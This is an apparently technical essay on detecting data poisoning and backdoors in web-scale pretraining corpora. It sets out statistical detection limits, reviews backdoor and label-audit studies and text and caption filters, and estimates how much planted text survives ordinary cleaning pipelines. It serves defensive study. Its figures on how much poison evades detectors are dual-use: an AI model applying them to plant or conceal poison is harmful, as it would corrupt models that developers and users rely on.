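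| Founding year given | Trusted reference | Suspect corpus |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 90% | 85.5% |
| 1987 | 2% | 6.9% |
| Any other | 8% | 7.6% |

Correct answers have fallen to 95% of their old share, so at most 95% of the suspect documents can come from the reference distribution, and at least 5% must have another source. The attacker might have written more than 5%, since the table would be the same if they wrote 10% of the documents and half of those matched the reference proportions. Without the reference column, the figures would also fit an unpoisoned corpus with an error rate of 14.5%.

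Patra and Sen turn this reasoning into a lower confidence bound that requires no assumptions about the unknown part. The error in their estimates shrinks at close to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. In a corpus of 260 million documents, an error of 1/√n is about 16,000 documents, so this kind of comparison would miss 250 planted ones.

A developer could use an old copy of the data as the reference. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proposes a statistical test, the Conformal Separability Test, for whether someone has poisoned a source that used to be clean, and offers a mathematical guarantee that the test can identify poisoning. But the developer needs to be sure that the source was clean at the start, and unpoisoned sources change too. The rapid growth of AI-generated text alone would make a recent crawl differ from an old one.

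Investigators could also check documents one by one, but if they chose them at random, they would examine about a million for each planted one they found. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (Black and Ye, 2025) studies how much checking an algorithm can avoid by choosing which samples to check. One problem is to decide whether the good part of a contaminated source is spread evenly over many categories. Unchecked samples can't settle this, because the contamination may exactly offset any unevenness.

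Suppose there are a million categories, half of the source is contaminated, and the algorithm must detect a departure of 10% in total variation distance. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it could use 200,000 documents with all of them checked by experts, a million with 40,000 checked, or 200 million with 200 checked. Black and Ye also prove that this trade-off is not possible when estimating a single proportion, such as the share of honest documents that give a wrong year. A developer needs that proportion to count errors.

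### Many weak clues

Counting documents or comparing proportions fails to reveal 250 poisoned documents in 260 million because both methods give every document the same weight. A developer can do better if poisoned documents are individually unusual. Suppose a detector gives each document a suspicion score, scaled so that scores for clean documents follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for poisoned documents follow the same curve shifted upwards by μ. The developer then has to determine whether all n scores come from the first curve or a small fraction δ come from the second.

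The statisticians Ingster and Jin independently found the smallest μ at which a test can tell. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, state the result using two exponents. One, β, describes how rare the poison is, and the other, r, how strongly it stands out:

δ = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r × ln n)

The detection boundary is

r = β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4

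r = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1

As n grows, the best test's chance of error falls to zero if r is above the boundary, while below it every test becomes no better than guessing. For 250 documents in 260 million, δ is one in 1.04 million, so

β = ln(1,040,000)/ln(260,000,000) = 13.85/19.38 ≈ 0.715

r = 0.715 − 0.5 = 0.215

μ = √(2 × 0.215 × 19.38) ≈ 2.9

Poison scores must therefore average about 2.9 standard deviations above honest ones to reveal that the corpus contains any poison. Picking out the poisoned documents reliably requires r to exceed β itself, which gives

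μ = √(2 × 0.715 × 19.38) ≈ 5.3

If the poisoned documents' average score is between 2.9 and 5.3, a developer can learn that someone poisoned the corpus but can't find most of the poisoned documents. About 500,000 clean documents score above 2.9 by chance, so a typical poisoned document with that score is hard to distinguish from them. Fewer than 20 clean documents score above 5.3, so poisoned documents that score higher than that are easier to distinguish.

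| Planted documents in 260 million | Average score needed to reveal an attack | Average score needed to pick out the poison |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 250 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 2,500 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

Planting more documents makes the attack much easier to notice but only slightly easier to clean up. The value in the middle column falls to zero at about 16,000 planted documents, which is the square root of the corpus size.

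The boundary is a limit for ever larger samples, and it is too optimistic about detection in a corpus of this size. With μ at 2.9, the most informative scores are around twice that value. About one honest document would score above 5.8, and the attack would add only half a document on average, which is no evidence of poisoning. With μ at 4, the developer would expect 5 documents above 5.5 in a clean corpus but would find about 22, because 17 of the planted ones also score that high. That would reveal the attack and expose a few of the planted documents, but more than 200 would still be hidden.

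A developer doesn't know in advance how many documents an attacker planted or how high they score, so they don't know where to look. The standard optimal test, which compares the probability of the data under the two explanations, requires both numbers. Donoho and Jin's alternative, higher criticism, requires neither. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young researcher who ran 250 significance tests and was delighted that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested scoring the whole set of tests:

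(11 − 12.5)/√(250 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ −0.43

A score of 2 or more would have suggested that the researcher's results were not all due to chance. Donoho and Jin calculate this score at every significance level up to some maximum and take the largest. For a corpus, this means trying every cutoff, comparing the number of documents above it with the number expected by chance, and keeping the highest score. Donoho and Jin prove that this test succeeds everywhere above the detection boundary.

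The largest of many scores will be fairly high even in unpoisoned data, so the alarm threshold has to be higher than 2. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) found in simulations that 5% of unpoisoned samples gave a value above about 4.75, and that level hardly changed between 1,000 and 125,000 scores. In the example with μ at 4, the cutoff of 5.5 alone gives a value of about 7.5.

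For an attack of 250 documents, checking only the highest score in the corpus has almost the same theoretical detection limit as higher criticism. The advantage of higher criticism grows with the size of the attack. With 5,000 planted documents, higher criticism can detect the attack if their average score is at least 1.5, while the highest score is informative only from an average of about 2.1.

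Real suspicion scores may not follow bell curves. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the boundary to a wide range of distributions. The boundary depends on how much more probable a high score is for poison than for honest text, specifically on the logarithm of that ratio at scores that fewer and fewer honest documents exceed. Higher criticism still reaches the boundary under mild conditions. The formula also covers bell curves of different widths. If poison scores have a variance of 1.5 instead of 1, the average poison score needed to reveal 250 planted documents falls from 2.9 to 2.2, because a few of them score very high.

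These limits apply only to a developer who reduces each document to one number. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) warns that doing this may discard useful information, and extends Cai and Wu's results to data with many dimensions. A poor detector might give planted documents an average score of 1, while a better one would give them 6.

### Not knowing how honest documents score

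To calculate how many documents should exceed a cutoff, the developer must know the distribution of scores for unpoisoned documents, which statisticians call the null distribution. Nobody knows this distribution for web text. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) stresses that the earlier results on higher criticism all assume the null distribution is known.

A small error in the assumed standard deviation of honest scores is enough to ruin the test. Suppose the true value is 1.05 and the developer believes it is 1. About 21 honest documents will then score above 5.5, when the developer expects about 5. The attack with μ at 4 produced almost the same number, so the developer would mistake an honest corpus for a poisoned one. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* makes the same point about large sets of significance tests, where a seemingly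 negligible error in the null distribution can substantially change the conclusions.

Bradley Efron showed that correlation between scores can cause such errors even when the distribution is right for each individual score. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* illustrates this with scores that share a random component. If any two honest scores have a correlation of 0.01, the centre of the collection typically moves by a tenth of a standard deviation. In the example corpus, that shift would move about 10 million honest documents across the zero mark. Web pages that copy from each other or come from the same software could easily have correlated scores.

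Efron's remedy is to estimate the null distribution from the data, assuming that most of the scores are not anomalous. Donoho and Jin do this in their 2015 review by subtracting the average of all the scores and dividing by the standard deviation, before applying higher criticism to gene measurements from cancer patients. This would correct the mistake about the width of the curve in the example above, but not a mistake about its shape. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* proves that, with enough data, a statistician can recover the centre and width of the null distribution even if nearly half of all scores are anomalous. The proof requires every score to contain random variation that follows a bell curve.

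Natural noise causes a further problem, because a detector that reacts to errors will give high scores to honest mistakes as well. The developer must then distinguish 8.6 million anomalies from 8.6 million plus 250. Carpentier and Verzelen (2017), in *Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model*, study the general problem of telling at most k₀ anomalies from k₀ + Δ. They measure how strong the extra anomalies must be by the average square of their true scores, before random variation. Leaving out constants, the requirement for a small Δ is

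ln(1 + √n/Δ), if k₀ is at most √n

ln(1 + k₀/Δ), if k₀ is larger than √n

In the example corpus, √n is about 16,000, so up to 16,000 honest anomalies make the problem no harder than having none. The requirement for 250 extra anomalies is then about 4.2. With 8.6 million honest anomalies, the requirement rises to about 10.4. The scores needed grow with the square root of the requirement, so they must be about 1.6 times as high.

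This is less damaging than 8.6 million honest errors might suggest, but the test has two conditions that are hard to meet. The developer must know that there are at most 8.6 million honest anomalies, whereas a range of 1.6% to 5.0% would put the number between 4.2 and 13 million. The 250 weakest anomalies in the corpus, planted or honest, must also meet the requirement. If thousands of honest errors barely affect the score, nobody can count the anomalies accurately enough to notice the planted ones.

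### The cost of tolerating honest variation

No honest corpus will match a reference perfectly. A sensible test therefore has to accept small differences and raise the alarm only over larger ones, which statisticians call tolerant testing. Suppose a developer sorts documents into m categories and compares their frequencies with the reference. The distance between the two is the sum of the absolute differences. The test must accept any distance up to a and reject any distance of b or more. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, prove that the number of documents it needs is of the order of

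√m/b² + (m/ln m) × max(a/b², (a/b²)²)

up to one logarithmic factor. The first term is the cost of testing without any tolerance, and the second is the price of the tolerance. They were surprised to find that this price depends on a/b² and not on a/b.

Documents about the firm can be sorted by which of 100 possible founding years they give. If 5% of them are poison and those all give the same false year, that year's share rises by up to 5 percentage points and the other years' shares fall by the same total, so the distance is up to 0.1. With no tolerance, the test needs about 1,000 documents. A tolerance of up to about 0.03 doesn't change the order of magnitude, but a tolerance of 0.05 raises the number to between 1,500 and 3,500, depending on the logarithmic factor. These figures leave out constants, but 5,000 documents might well be enough.

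No number of documents is enough if honest variation alone can reach a distance of 0.1, because a must be smaller than b. When the whole corpus is compared, 250 poisoned documents create a distance of at most about two in a million, so honest variation would have to stay below that. Even with no tolerance for honest variation, a test with 100 categories would need nearly 3 trillion documents, more than ten times the number of pages in Common Crawl.

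A developer could try to improve the test by specifying both explanations completely, as two distributions p and q. The usual method divides each document's probability under p by its probability under q and multiplies these ratios together. A few contaminated documents could dominate the product, so Peter Huber's robust version puts upper and lower limits on each document's ratio. The right limits depend on how much contamination there is.

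Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, show that Huber's test can be extremely sensitive to the assumed amount of contamination. For one pair of distributions they construct, underestimating the contamination by a tiny fraction of its value makes the sum of the test's two error rates approach 1, the same as for guessing. Overestimating it slightly is safer, but can greatly increase the number of documents needed. Their pair has only three possible outcomes and they chose it to be difficult, so most practical tests may be less fragile. They also prove that changing the contamination by an amount of the order of its square never changes the number of documents needed by more than a constant factor. With a background rate of 3.3%, the square is about 0.1 percentage points, and estimates of natural noise are far less precise than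 that.

Robust mean testing doesn't require the developer to know what the attack looks like. Each document is represented as a list of d numbers, scaled so that clean documents average zero and each number has a standard deviation of 1. The test is used to distinguish an average of zero from one that has shifted by at least α in some unknown direction. Natural noise contaminates a fraction ε of the documents, and the poison causes the shift to be detected.

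The obvious method is to add up all the lists and check whether the total is unusually long, in the geometric sense. Canonne and colleagues point out that a single corrupted document can make this method fail, even if the developer first removes obvious outliers. Suppose d is 10,000 and there are 1,600 documents. If all are clean, each list has a length of about 100 and their sum has a length of about 4,000, or 16 million when squared. A real movement of 0.5 would add 640,000 to the squared length. An adversary who has seen the sample can add one document of ordinary length that points in the same direction as the sum. That raises the length to about 4,100 and adds about 810,000 to its square, more than the real movement would.

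Better tests exist, but none can work when the poisoned fraction α is smaller than the background rate ε. They therefore cannot detect 250 planted documents in the whole corpus. If those documents differed from the rest by three standard deviations, they would move the average by about three millionths of a standard deviation, while ε is 3.3%.

The documents about the firm are more promising. If 5% of them are poison and differ by three standard deviations, α is 0.15. The formulas from Canonne and colleagues, without constants and logarithmic factors, then give these requirements for d = 10,000:

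| Contamination | Order of the number of documents needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | √d/α² | 4,400 |
| 3.3%, by an adversary who has not seen the sample | The largest of √d/α², dε³/α⁴ and the smaller of d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and dε/α² | 7,500 |
| 3.3%, by an adversary who has seen the sample | The larger of √d/α² and dε²/α⁴ | 21,500 |

About 5,000 documents would be just enough for the developer to run the test on text without natural noise, but too few in the other two cases. Natural noise fits the second row better than the third, because honest writers make their mistakes without seeing the sample. It may require even fewer documents than the second row lists. If the bad documents are independent draws from one distribution, the proven minimum for these values is 4,400, and Canonne and colleagues conjecture that a test can achieve it. A fast test, however, would probably still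 need about 21,500.

The third row applies even if the adversary can only add documents and never remove any. Blanc and Valiant note that, for suitable values of d, α and ε, a task that needs n documents when the adversary has not seen the sample needs about n^(4/3) when the adversary has. If n is 1,000, that is about 10,000 documents. Vallinayagam and colleagues find almost no gap when the task is to tell which of two fully specified distributions the data came from. A developer who knows what a particular attack would look like therefore loses little if the attacker has seen the data.

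## Finding the poisoned documents

A test of the whole corpus can reveal an attack without identifying the documents responsible. To delete the poison, a developer needs a detector that classifies each document separately. Poison is so rare that most of the documents flagged by even a very accurate detector will be clean.

Suppose a detector catches all 250 poisoned documents in the corpus of 260 million and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. That is about 260,000 clean documents, so only about one flag in a thousand is right. In general,

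share of flags that are right = δt / (δt + (1 − δ)f)

where t is the share of the poison that the detector catches and f is the share of clean documents that it flags by mistake. With δ just under one in a million, f would also have to be about one in a million for half of the flags to be right.

Deleting everything the detector flags would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, far less than ordinary quality filters discard. People could also check the flagged documents by hand. At three minutes each, this would take 13,000 hours, or about three months for 26 people. However, a reader often can't tell a planted mistake from an honest one, so checking might do little to identify the poisoned documents.

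The deletions would also fall unevenly. Many detectors look for unusual documents, so they tend to wrongly flag text that is rare but legitimate, such as pages in a minor dialect or about an obscure illness. If half of the wrong flags fell on the rarest 0.1% of the corpus, the developer would lose half of that text. Feldman's theorem suggests that losing it would hurt the model, because a learner that can't fit one-off examples makes more errors.

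Searching for false statements instead of unusual text doesn't solve the problem. A perfect fact-checker, which flagged every document with a factual error and no others, would flag the roughly 4.7 million documents in the corpus that contain honest mistakes, and only one flagged document in 19,000 would be poisoned. It would also miss any backdoor whose planted text contains no false statement.

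Poisoned documents are much easier to find within one subject. If about 840 of the 5,000 documents that mention the firm get its founding year wrong by mistake, 23% of the documents the fact-checker flags would be poisoned. A developer who flagged only documents with the attacker's year would do better. If the accidental errors are spread over 30 years, about 28 documents give that year by mistake, and 90% of the flags are correct. If the attacker's year is next to the true one, about 200 documents may give it by mistake, and the share drops to 56%. A developer who only wants the model to give the right year can delete all the flagged documents, planted or not, but first has to know that the firm is the target.

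### Backdoors and natural features

Two papers reach seemingly contradictory conclusions about whether a defender can find backdoors because they make different assumptions about what the defender has available. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* offers a proof that any effective attack is detectable.

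Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a theorem. They added hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Models trained on the altered dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. Yet each altered picture still showed a cat and was labelled correctly, so an honest contributor might have supplied it too. Backdoors can also arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 towards "deer".

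A detector would have to classify the hats as an attack and the antlers as clean data, although both have the same kind of effect on a model. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on an assumption about the data or the attack, and they identify the assumptions behind earlier defences.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside a trained model | An attacker who knows the defence makes the groups overlap |
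| The trigger has a known form, such as a small change to the image | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poison never improves accuracy on clean examples | The poisoned examples have correct labels and teach the model something true |
| A model can learn well from common features alone | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

Manoj and Blum proved that filtering and robust generalization are closely related, but their proof assumes the defender knows the possible triggers in advance.

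Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature changes the model. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples that have the feature, when k other examples with it are in the training data. The strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

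A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because each extra photograph makes the model noticeably better at recognising the breed, whereas grass is a weak feature. The assumption is that, at a chosen value of k, the trigger is stronger by some margin than every other feature that occurs in the same number of examples.

It is fairly reasonable to assume that the trigger is stronger than any natural feature. A successful backdoor takes the model from poor to good performance on triggered examples, so each poisoned example must make a large difference at some point along the way. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would itself make a better backdoor, and the defender would have just as much reason to worry about it.

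To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This let them estimate how much each training image affects the model's output on every other one. They looked for a group of images that strongly reinforce each other. If the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough, the group with the strongest mutual reinforcement consists of exactly the poisoned images. An exact search for that group is too slow in practice, so they used an approximate search to score the images and usually deleted the top 10%.

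They tried this on eight attacks in which poison made up between 1.5% and 10% of the data. The models classified 11% to 76% of triggered images correctly without a defence, and 83% to 85% after the deletions. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, partly because in some tests most of the deleted images were clean. When 750 images were poisoned, for example, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images were clean.

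In one of the eight tests, the assumption failed at first. A random half of the data already contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% of the data fixed this. But the researchers noticed the problem by comparing their estimates with the true list of poisoned images, which a defender wouldn't have.

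Nobody could train 100,000 large language models to search a web corpus this way. The assumption that the poison is the strongest feature is also harder to believe for such a corpus. Many legitimate subjects appear in only a few hundred of 260 million documents. If those are the only pages about a local law or a small language, each may change the model as much as a planted document does, so the strongest feature could be something the developer wants to keep.

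### What a proof of detection needs

The proof that effective attacks are detectable uses conformal prediction, a method that assigns each input a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. It gives every possible label a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the training data, and keeps the labels that score above a threshold ε. If the training examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

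Now take two independent datasets from honest sources. Both sets of labels contain the true one with a probability of at least (1 − ε)², so they should rarely have no label in common. With ε at 5%, this happens at most

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

of the time. If it happens more often, something is wrong with one of the datasets.

The paper calls an attack effective on a triggered input if the attacker's label scores below the threshold with the clean data and is the only label above it with the poisoned data. No label then scores above the threshold in both cases, so detectability follows almost directly from the definition.

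The two claims are compatible because computing one of those sets requires the clean data, which the defender in Khaddaj et al. doesn't have. Without a clean copy of ImageNet to show that the new hats changed the model, a defender can't tell whether the hats were always there.

The test also flags inputs, not training examples, so it helps a defender who already has some triggered inputs but doesn't show which training images to delete. The researchers tried it on 500 triggered and 500 clean images held out of the training data. With poison at 0.01% of CIFAR-10, or five images, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time. The test missed between 6.2% and 6.6% of the triggered images, depending on the threshold, and flagged no clean ones. With poison at 1%, it missed about 1.3% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the clean ones.

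Several other conditions are hard to meet for web text. The proof covers labelled data with a finite number of labels, but a language model generates free text. Its formal definition of an attack covers changing existing examples but not adding new ones, as an attacker does by publishing web pages. The paper also does not establish how much clean data the test needs.

Defences that compare suspect data with a trusted sample may fail even when that sample is almost clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests of five such defences, all of which broke down when less than 1% of the trusted sample was poisoned. One did worse than chance with a single poisoned image in a sample of 100.

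### Planted labels and honest mistakes

Poisoned labels are a simpler case, because software for finding accidental labelling mistakes already exists. Dey and Islam (2026) tested several of these tools in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, using a backdoor attack that changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels and leaves the images unchanged.

One audit counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours have a different label from its own. Its accuracy depended heavily on which model's features were used to measure similarity. In a test where the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, features from a model trained on the poisoned labels gave an AUROC of 54.6%, barely better than guessing. Features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels, gave 96.7%. A model of the original design trained on correct labels gave 99.5%, so the design did not cause the low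 score. Training on the poisoned labels had led the model to place mislabelled images near others with the same label, which hid them from the audit. By analogy, a language model trained on a suspect corpus may be poorly suited to finding the poisoned documents in it.

A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. On the dogs and cats, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding accidental label errors, had an AUROC of 95.9%, slightly higher than the 95.1% for an audit that compares each image with the average of its class. Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 images that each method ranked most suspicious, then trained new models on the rest. The attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-average audit. AUROC reflects the whole ranking from most to least suspicious, but a developer deletes only the images at the top, where Confident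 Learning had found far fewer of the planted labels.

The number of clean images lost also varied widely. When the attacker wanted trucks classified as deer, the class-average audit deleted 69 clean images to catch 90% of the planted labels, while SPECTRE, an older defence that searches the poisoned model's features, deleted 8,555. On dogs and cats, the class-average audit deleted 2,082 clean images, and SPECTRE never reached 90% even when it deleted half of every class.

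Dogs and cats are harder because some of them look alike. Dey and Islam found 265 dog images, but no truck images, that could take the attacker's label and still agree with at least half of their neighbours. The class-average audit cut the attack's success rate on trucks from 99.7% to 0.2%, but the attack on dogs still succeeded 24.3% of the time.

This is fairly direct evidence that natural ambiguity gives poison some cover, but more ambiguity did not give more cover. Two other pairs of classes had 72 and 82 ambiguous images, and about the same share of the attack survived in both. The trucks were also the only case tested with no ambiguous images.

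The main experiments do not add accidental labelling mistakes to the planted ones, so they measure how well an audit finds false labels, not how well it separates planted labels from accidental ones. An audit that looks for labels that don't fit the picture has no obvious way to tell the two apart. If another 1,500 labels had been wrong by accident, only half the labels flagged by an audit that caught every false label and nothing else would have been planted.

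The class-average audit's success also depended on the attacker not planning for it. When the attacker knew about it, the audit caught only 1.4% of the planted labels for dogs and cats. Counting neighbours, a cruder method, caught 58.5% of the same labels.

### Screening text and captions

Text has no label to check, so detectors look for documents that are unusual or unsuitable. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a collection of mathematics problems. Fine-tuning is a later stage of training that adapts a model to a task. They ran each of three text anomaly detectors on the questions, the answers and the two together, which gave nine combinations.

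Five of the nine methods found no poison at all. The best one caught 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another caught 40%, but only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Furukawa and Oprea set all nine to flag 2% of the examples, which was roughly the true share of poison, a figure that a real defender wouldn't know.

A language model that judged each example on its relevance, safety and other qualities did no better. It caught 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, about the same share as in a random sample. The poisoned examples were on topic and contained nothing harmful, so there was little in any one of them for the model to flag.

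*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this problem by starting from what an attack needs to work. A small group of poisoned examples must push the model in the same direction, so the examples are likely to share some pattern. The paper's filter, built for collections of captioned images, looks for phrases that recur across captions and for captions unlike those of similar pictures. It combines several such clues and automatically sets how much to delete.

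Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean examples. Searching for what poisoned examples have in common therefore worked much better here than judging each example separately. This fits the calculations for documents that give the same wrong year.

Clean data also contains shared patterns. The filter deleted between 5% and 10% of the examples in collections with no poison, and 20% when the collection combined several sources, so a developer can't take a large number of deletions as a sign of an attack. A web corpus combines far more sources than these tests did.

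The filter also failed when little of the data was poisoned. When Li and colleagues varied the poison rate in one attack, the filter missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. A poison rate of one in a million is tens of thousands of times lower than 5%.

Attackers who knew how the filter worked could sometimes evade it, but doing so sometimes weakened the attack. In one test the filter found only 1% of the poison, but the attack's success rate without a defence had fallen from 87% to 8%. In another, the filter found 13% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded 16% of the time after filtering.

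In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that harmful training data can get through content screening even when the defender knows about the attack. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) also found that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Human inspection is no more reliable. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators looked at images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels the attacker had not changed.

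### Starting from known examples

A developer who has confirmed a few poisoned examples can search for others like them. Han and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. They gave their detector 20 known clean images, two from each class, and two known poisoned images. The detector scored every other image by how closely it resembled each group.

Against three attacks, each at three strengths, the detector found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. Between 35% and 51% of the images it deleted were clean. After the deletions, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. The detector was less effective against four backdoor attacks, which succeeded 90% to 94% of the time without a defence and 13% to 46% of the time with the detector.

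The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. In one comparison, the detector deleted around 200 clean images when the known clean examples covered every class evenly, and between 1,500 and 2,200 when Han and colleagues picked the examples at random. Covering ten classes of image is easy, but no one could collect a verified example of every kind of legitimate web page, and the kinds left out would probably be the rare ones.

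### How much of the poison has to go

Finding most of the poisoned documents may do almost nothing to stop an attack. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large image collections for everyday objects that often appear beside other things, such as jeans, wheels and chain-link fences. They then deliberately mislabeled pictures that contained one of these objects, turning a naturally occurring object into a trigger.

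Wenger and colleagues tested existing defences on six datasets built this way. Spectral signatures, which looks for examples that stand out inside a trained model, found about 65% of the poison. Two other defences found 9.7% and 4.0%. Yet when they deleted everything spectral signatures had flagged and retrained the model, the attack's accuracy fell by only 4% on average.

The amount of poison left probably explains much of this. Poisoned pictures made up 20% of the training data, so removing 65% of them still left a dataset that was at least 8% poison, and many backdoor attacks succeed with far less.

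Li and colleagues saw something similar in one of their 19 attacks. Their filter removed 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of the same attack, they deleted only the poisoned examples that the filter had found, and the success rate was 79.0%. When they deleted all of the poison, the success rate was 1.6%.

In other cases, removing only some of the poison worked. On Tiny ImageNet, Han and colleagues' detector found only half of the 250 poisoned images, but removing them cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. The attack was already weak, so it may have needed most of the poisoned images to work.

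Dey and Islam found that catching more planted labels eventually stopped helping. When the attacker knew about one of the audits, a defence that caught 45.0% of the planted labels left the model only about two percentage points safer than a defence that caught 28.4%. Each defence had only three training runs, so that difference could be due to chance.

A detector's catch rate is a poor guide to safety, because an attack's success depends on whether enough poisoned documents remain. Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents can install a backdoor in a language model. If an attacker planted 2,500 and a detector caught 90% of them, the remaining 250 could still be enough.

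### From test sets to a web corpus

In most of these experiments, poison made up at least 1% of the data. The table below applies the detectors' measured error rates to the example corpus, where poison is a millionth of all documents but 5% of those that mention the firm.

| Detector | Poison caught | Clean examples wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right in the whole corpus | Flags that would be right among the firm's documents |
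|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-average label audit, trucks and deer | 90% | 0.14% | 1 in 1,600 | 97% |
| Comparison with 22 known images | 96% to 100% | 0.6% to 1.0% | 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 11,000 | 83% to 90% |
| Best text anomaly detector | 39% | 1.3% | 1 in 35,000 | 61% |
| Class-average label audit, dogs and cats | 90% | 4.3% | 1 in 50,000 | 52% |
| Filter for captioned images | 98% | 5.4% | 1 in 57,000 | 49% |

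Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on each detector working as well on web pages as on its own test data and not losing accuracy as poison becomes rarer. The last column also depends on the firm's documents containing no more anomalies than the test data did. A detector that reacted to wrong founding years would also flag many of the 840 honest mistakes.

Still, narrowing the search helps far more than switching detectors. About half of the weakest detector's flags are correct when it searches only the firm's documents, while one in 1,600 of the strongest detector's flags is correct when it searches the whole corpus. A developer could first look for subjects with an unexplained excess of one claim, then judge the individual documents on those subjects.

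The documents that plant a backdoor may not share a subject to search for, because the same trigger can appear in documents about anything. The developer would have to narrow the search by something else the documents share, such as the website they came from or the week they appeared.

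## What ordinary data cleaning lets through

Developers discard most of a web crawl before training to get rid of junk, whether or not they suspect an attack, and some planted text goes with it. This routine cleaning protects a model by reducing the number of planted documents. It also reduces their share of the corpus, but only if it removes a larger fraction of planted text than of ordinary text.

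### What each step removes

The Allen Institute for AI releases its language models with their data and code. Its paper *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the cleaning steps and gives the number of web documents left after each one.

| Step | What developers built it to remove | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Page code, menus and other clutter | 252.6 billion |
| Heuristic rules and language filter | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
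| Deduplication | Exact copies, near copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Quality classifier and final selection | Text unlike the examples that the developers prefer | 3.15 billion |

The order of the cleaning steps varies between developers, and many run the quality classifier before deduplication. *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact copies before applying a blocklist of spam and adult sites. Removing copies cut the corpus from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and the blocklist reduced it to 39.1 billion.

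Heuristic rules measure simple things such as a page's length or its share of symbols, and a wrong founding year changes neither.

These rules also miss fluent text with little content. *FLUX* (2026) notes that removing it usually takes a trained classifier. In *Olmo 3*, the classifier's good training examples were mostly exchanges with chatbots, plus simple explanations that people had written for each other online, and its bad examples were ordinary web text. A page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer, whether or not the answer is right. Other developers' classifiers look for educational value, according to *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), but an educational page can still give the wrong date.

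*Olmo 3* reports that deduplication removed three-quarters of the documents that reached that stage. This limits any error, accidental or planted, that spreads through exact copies. It also discards the record of how many copies there were, so a developer who wants to look for suspicious repetition has to do so before deduplicating.

None of these cleaning steps was designed to check whether a statement is true or why someone wrote it. The blocklist comes closest to a check on intent, since it lists sites with a record of spam.

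### How much planted text survives

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured what the *Olmo 3* filters do to planted text. They found reader comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot. Without posting anything on real websites, they replaced comments in their own copies of those pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the copies through the cleaning steps.

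| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Heuristic rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

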